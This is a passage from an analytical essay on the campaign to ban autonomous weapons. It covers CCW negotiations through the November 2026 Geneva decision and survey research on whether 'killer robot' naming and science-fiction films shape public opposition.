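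Rosert and Sauer pointed out that the CCW decides by consensus out of habit, since the convention doesn't strictly require it, and suggested pressing for majority votes. They advised against moving to another forum, at least for now, because only 30 member states backed a ban in 2020 and no influential government had taken the lead, as Canada did on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions.

Carpenter drew the opposite conclusion in the World Politics Review column, arguing that campaigners had always used the CCW mainly to recruit friendly governments, so its failure in 2021 freed those governments to start treaty talks elsewhere. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns had each left the CCW after one unsuccessful attempt. Carpenter gave three reasons why this campaign had taken longer: the pandemic, speculative harm combined with the lack of a great power willing to lead, and disagreement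 about what exactly is wrong with the weapons. The column does not list science fiction among them, which suggests that Carpenter, the scholar who had studied the films most closely, did not consider them a main obstacle, though a short column may leave some causes out.

The second reason needs some qualification. Carpenter credits the Soviet Union, and later Russia, with much of the impetus behind earlier bans on weapons not yet in wide use, including blinding lasers. Rosert and Sauer, in their history of the laser ban, give the leading roles to Sweden and France and describe the United States as a late convert. In both accounts, a major military power came to support a ban, which has not happened with autonomous weapons.

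Carpenter also predicted that governments would not hold their next meeting on a treaty in Geneva. They were still meeting there almost five years later.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The CCW's next review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Halfway through the week, the coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement, about half the countries in the world (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The figure is not strictly comparable with the 30 that Rosert and Sauer counted, since a government can want binding rules without wanting a complete ban. Even so, it suggests that their worry about numbers mostly no longer applies.

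After talks that ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the 128 member countries agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said that some governments had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The same report says that most governments favoured a legally binding agreement, but countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to accept one. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that countries will keep talking until 2028.

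Futuristic imagery was probably not the main obstacle to a treaty. In 2017 Russia could say that no working examples of the weapons existed. By 2026 armies were using autonomous technology in war, so people no longer needed films to picture the weapons, yet the same few governments still refused to commit themselves. They seem reluctant for the ordinary reason that they have a weapon and expect to need it. Under a consensus rule, their reluctance is enough to stop a treaty, whatever other governments think of the campaign's name. The imagery may have delayed the campaign in its early years, when governments could still use "this is science fiction" as an excuse, but nobody has measured by how much.

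The campaign called the decision a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a legally binding treaty. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, stressed that armies were already deploying the technology. The Future of Life Institute urged frustrated governments to take the issue to another assembly, much as Carpenter had recommended after the 2021 conference.

The campaign's themes have changed too. The website that carries Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* emphasises race, gender and "digital dehumanisation", the campaign's term for the way technology reduces human value. The campaign's stated policy there is to call for law that ensures human control over force, which is close to what Rosert and Sauer recommended. Some focus on the future remains, since the site also shows the winners of a youth art contest called "Future 2045".

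Reporters can also point to a more familiar machine, the drone. When activists protested outside the UN during the conference, the news agency EFE explained autonomous weapons as things like unsupervised drones, in a report ABC Color published as *Activistas protestan ante la ONU para pedir un tratado* (2026). Picture editors have been slower to change. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) previewed the conference in terms of civilian protection and algorithmic warfare, but its lead picture was a stock image labelled "killer robots army".

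## Whether killer-robot imagery changes public opinion

Carpenter's interviews and observations cover activists and diplomats, so they cannot show how anyone else reacts to killer robots. Yet much of the argument over the campaign concerns the public. Critics who accused campaigners of scaremongering assumed that the name frightens people. Campaigners who hinted to governments that they could start using Terminator language assumed the same, and Solovyeva and Hynek also theorize that exaggerated imagery raises public fear. Survey researchers sometimes make the same guess. *Adopting AI* (2023), based on surveys from 2018 and 2020, reports lower support for autonomous weapons than for AI in cyber defence. It suggests that films such as The Terminator may be one reason, but does not test the idea.

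The public's reasons also matter for a legal argument. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch appealed to the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and refers states to the "dictates of the public conscience" on matters that no treaty yet covers. Lawyers disagree about what the clause requires, but an appeal to the public conscience looks weak if people oppose autonomous weapons mainly because a campaign gave the weapons a frightening name.

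### Testing the name

In 2013, soon after the campaign's launch, Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov, which matched the sample on age, gender, race, region, party and several other traits. Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40% of the whole sample who strongly opposed them. Another 10% strongly favoured them, 16% somewhat favoured them and 18% were unsure. The campaign for a ban had the support of 53%. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops, but this result deserves little weight because a representative sample of 1,000 Americans contains only a handful of them.

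The survey also tested the effect of wording, as Carpenter described in a later post on Duck of Minerva. The first question asked how people felt about letting machines choose targets. Half the sample read a version in dry military language about weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". The second question, about the ban, referred to "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" for half the sample and to the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" for the other half. The wording made almost no difference to either answer, and any difference fell within the survey's margin of error. Carpenter concluded that NGOs were channelling a concern people already had.

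*How to Engage the Public* (2015), a paper on the ethics of polling about autonomous weapons, gives good reason to expect a difference. It warns that emotional cues and language that makes a machine sound like a person can bias answers about robots. The phrase "lethal robots" has some of both. But "killer robots" appeared only in the second question, which asked people to judge a campaign. By then they had all just read a question about machines choosing whom to kill, so the name may have had little further effect.

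A survey cannot distinguish a difference within the margin of error from chance, but a real difference may still exist. With two groups of 500 and opinion fairly evenly divided, the margin of error on the gap between them is about six percentage points. If the name "killer robots" raised opposition by five points, a valuable gain for a campaign, a survey of this size would miss the effect more than half the time. To show that the name has no meaningful effect, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small an effect counts as negligible, then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

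Opposing effects can also cancel out in an average. One reader of Carpenter's post worried that "killer robots" sounded like a comic book and would make people take the issue less seriously. Carpenter replied that the experiment was partly meant to test whether the name had that effect or the opposite one. But if the name frightened some respondents and amused as many others, the two groups' averages would look the same.

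The survey is still strong evidence against the charge that the campaign's language created the opposition. People who read the dry wording opposed the weapons about as often as people who read about robots, so the name could have added a little at most. But the survey tested the campaign's vocabulary, not the influence of the films. A person who reads "autonomous weapon" may think of the Terminator unprompted, and one of the unsure respondents wrote that the idea sounded like "the terminator in real life". If both halves of the sample already had the same film in mind, changing a few words would make little difference, however much the film had shaped their views. Carpenter also didn't show respondents any pictures, although pictures were a large part of what critics and campaigners complained about.

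### People who watch a lot of science fiction

Carpenter and Kevin Young, a colleague at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied the effect of the films themselves in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (International Studies Quarterly, 2018), which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so Carpenter and Young could test for priming, meaning whether being reminded of the films first changed people's answers.

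Across the whole sample, neither the name "killer robots" nor the priming had a significant effect on opinion. Only the most devoted science fiction viewers were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. When respondents explained their opinions in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

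This is probably the 2013 survey again. Both analyses used 1,000 Americans and compared the same names, and in 2013 Carpenter described the wording experiment as part of a new project on popular culture. Young and Carpenter also mention "an earlier exploratory analysis" that found no effect of the name, which sounds very much like the blog post, and say the result held after they controlled for other influences on people's answers. Their summary does not say outright that the data are the same, but it is safer to count the two null results on the name as one piece of evidence.

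Young and Carpenter call the result for heavy viewers a strong effect, which overstates what the design can show because viewing habits were not randomly assigned. Science fiction fans may differ from other people in age, education or interest in technology, any of which could influence their views on armed robots. People who already distrust machines may also enjoy films in which machines go wrong. Statistical controls can account only for differences that researchers measured.

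The researchers did control the order of the questions, so the stronger reaction among fans who answered the film questions first is better evidence that films can affect opinion, at least for the length of a survey. But half the sample reported their viewing after thinking about autonomous weapons, which may have affected the films they remembered. Devoted fans were also a small part of the sample. If they made up a tenth of it, the comparison would be between two groups of about 50 people, and the gap would need to reach nearly 20 points to be distinguishable from chance. The result is worth trying to replicate, but it is too fragile to support much of a conclusion.

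### The argument with Michael Horowitz

Even if the name makes little difference, the weapons' military usefulness might affect opinion. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested this in a study published in Research & Politics in 2016. He asked some people a version of Carpenter's question with no added context. By Carpenter's account on Duck of Minerva, 48% of this group opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Others first read a scenario, which might say that the weapons would protect American troops, were more effective than the alternatives, or were no more effective. The participants were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and may not resemble the country as a whole.

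*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, gives figures for a 2015 American online experiment that appears to be Horowitz's. Support for autonomous weapons reached 61% when they protected soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, but was 41% when they were used to attack and worked no better. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to claim that public opposition shows autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause.

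Carpenter objected that Horowitz had not measured the public conscience, because a conscience concerns what people think is right and Horowitz had invited them to think about what was useful. Carpenter compared this with asking whether people would support torture if a bomb were about to explode and torture were sure to work. Some people will say yes, but they may still have moral objections to torture. The scenarios were also one-sided. None described robots that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians, although people in Carpenter's survey had raised such fears themselves. Carpenter preferred to ask a neutral question and then let people explain their answers. In the 2013 survey, opponents mostly gave moral reasons, while supporters mostly wanted to protect their own forces and seldom mentioned protecting civilians.

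Carpenter also cited Horowitz's data as showing that 50% of respondents remained strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. That figure is hard to accept, because only 48% opposed the weapons, strongly or otherwise, when given no scenario. In the scenario where support reached 61%, at most 39% could have been opposed. The 50% figure may come from one of the less favourable scenarios.

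Horowitz replied that he had claimed only that opinion varies with context, and that Carpenter agreed. He argued that most people know little about autonomous weapons and will form their views while politicians, officers and campaigners argue, so researchers should want to know how those arguments affect opinion. He added that no question is neutral, and that Carpenter's own could not separate people who dislike autonomy from people who dislike weapons. He had left out scenarios with worse-performing weapons because Carpenter had already shown widespread opposition, which he expected such scenarios to increase.

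In a longer version, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz questioned whether conscience excludes thinking about consequences. The Martens Clause does not say that it does. Carpenter was unpersuaded and replied in the comments that the experiment had in effect asked people to switch their consciences off.

Both of them treat Horowitz's scenarios as a way of framing the question, but the scenarios also add facts, which the label "killer robot" does not. Someone who changes their mind on hearing that an autonomous weapon will save soldiers' lives may be reasoning well. A person can sincerely object to killing and still make an exception for self-defence. Horowitz's results therefore show that many people's moral objections to these weapons are not absolute, but not that people lack such objections. Carpenter is right that Horowitz left out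 scenarios in which the weapons malfunctioned, killed civilians or performed worse than the alternatives.

### What people expect machines to get wrong

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later tested the arguments that campaigners use. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an article in Security Studies, they surveyed 999 Americans online in June 2022. Participants read about a United Nations force fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The UN commander had found a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with either a drone flown by a human pilot or one that picked its own target. Participants said which drone they would prefer.

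Among participants given no further information, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The other 93% did not necessarily want a ban, since someone may prefer one weapon without wishing to outlaw the other. Other participants read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and their odds of choosing the autonomous one were about twice as high. A third group read that the piloted drone made such mistakes slightly more often, and their odds were about ten times those of the equal-risk group. These ratios imply that roughly 13% of the equal-risk group and about 60% of the third group chose the autonomous drone. Making the piloted drone much worse did not significantly increase support further, so a sizeable minority still preferred a human pilot even when that meant more civilian deaths.

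The second group learned only that the machine was no worse, so given the jump between the first two groups, many people must have assumed it was worse. Rosendorf and colleagues checked this with another 300 Americans, who put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

Other arguments had less influence. Telling participants that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 41% thought being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a pilot, but 71% saw no difference in human dignity. This is a problem for Rosert and Sauer's proposal that campaigners rely more on dignity. It also means that the public is most persuaded by the campaign's argument about civilians, which better technology might one day answer.

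Rosendorf and colleagues suggest that robot apocalypses in popular culture add to people's distrust of the technology, although they did not test this. The idea is plausible, and it would explain how films could matter while the campaign's name does not. Someone who has watched films about machines running out of control for thirty years may well guess that an autonomous drone will hit the wrong people more than half the time. But the distrust could also come from seeing phones and satnavs fail, or from news reports of real accidents with automated weapons. If films did create the distrust, it was not very firm, since one sentence about error rates changed many people's answers.

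Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka then worked with Anja Dahlmann on a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), people in all four countries responded to information about risk in much the same way. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

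### Attitudes since 2018

Nobody seems to have repeated Young and Carpenter's experiment, but more recent research is relevant to parts of it. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey 2026) used two American election surveys to sort people by their reasons for opposing autonomous weapons. Moral conviction was common, and some people's views depended on the consequences of using the weapons, especially whether civilians would be safer. These findings give some support to both sides of the earlier argument, and they can be explained without films.

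*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89 out of 7. A question about an offensive weapon would probably have met more resistance.

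Jungherr and colleagues found that people who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to accept its military uses. This belief predicted their answers better than anything else the researchers measured. Moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions reduced support for the fully autonomous system, but hardly affected attitudes to military AI in general.

More surprisingly, people who saw AI as riskier were slightly more favourable to military AI, including the fully autonomous system. The risks they were asked about included lost jobs and manipulated voters, but also loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence, which are roughly the themes of the Terminator films. If fear of a robot revolt were behind opposition to autonomous weapons, one would expect these people to be less favourable. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people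 who think AI is powerful and dangerous want their own side to have it. A single survey cannot confirm that, and this one had no questions about films and no comparison of names, so it supports the 2018 findings only indirectly.

There is less support for the claim about science-fiction fans. Surveys have often found that people who watch more science fiction view other technologies, including artificial intelligence and gene editing, more favourably. Weapons may be different, since a viewer can enjoy stories about clever machines without wanting them armed. Still, these results make it unlikely that science fiction simply teaches people to fear technology. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of the research, describes the genre's effect on ordinary people as complex and heavily dependent on context.

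Interviews help explain how films can be so familiar yet have so little measurable effect. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Lilla Vicsek and Robert Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. They asked the students to imagine a terrible future with AI and a wonderful one, and asked separately what they really expected. The students imagined terrible futures easily, often giving *The Terminator* as their first example, but their good futures were vague. About a third just named a film and assumed the interviewer would understand. Three quarters of the students did not like science fiction, so these images reach well beyond its fans.

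But the students used the films as shorthand, rarely as forecasts, and tended to expect milder versions of the same problems. This is close to an informing effect, in which the films serve as background knowledge. It also fits the lack of any general effect in the 2018 experiment, since reminding people of a film they already know and do not take literally gives them little reason to change their minds. Sixty students in one city cannot show how common this is, and Vicsek and Pinter asked about AI in general, not about weapons. A direct test would randomly assign people to watch a killer-robot film or something else, then ask about autonomous weapons some weeks later, when the film was no longer fresh.
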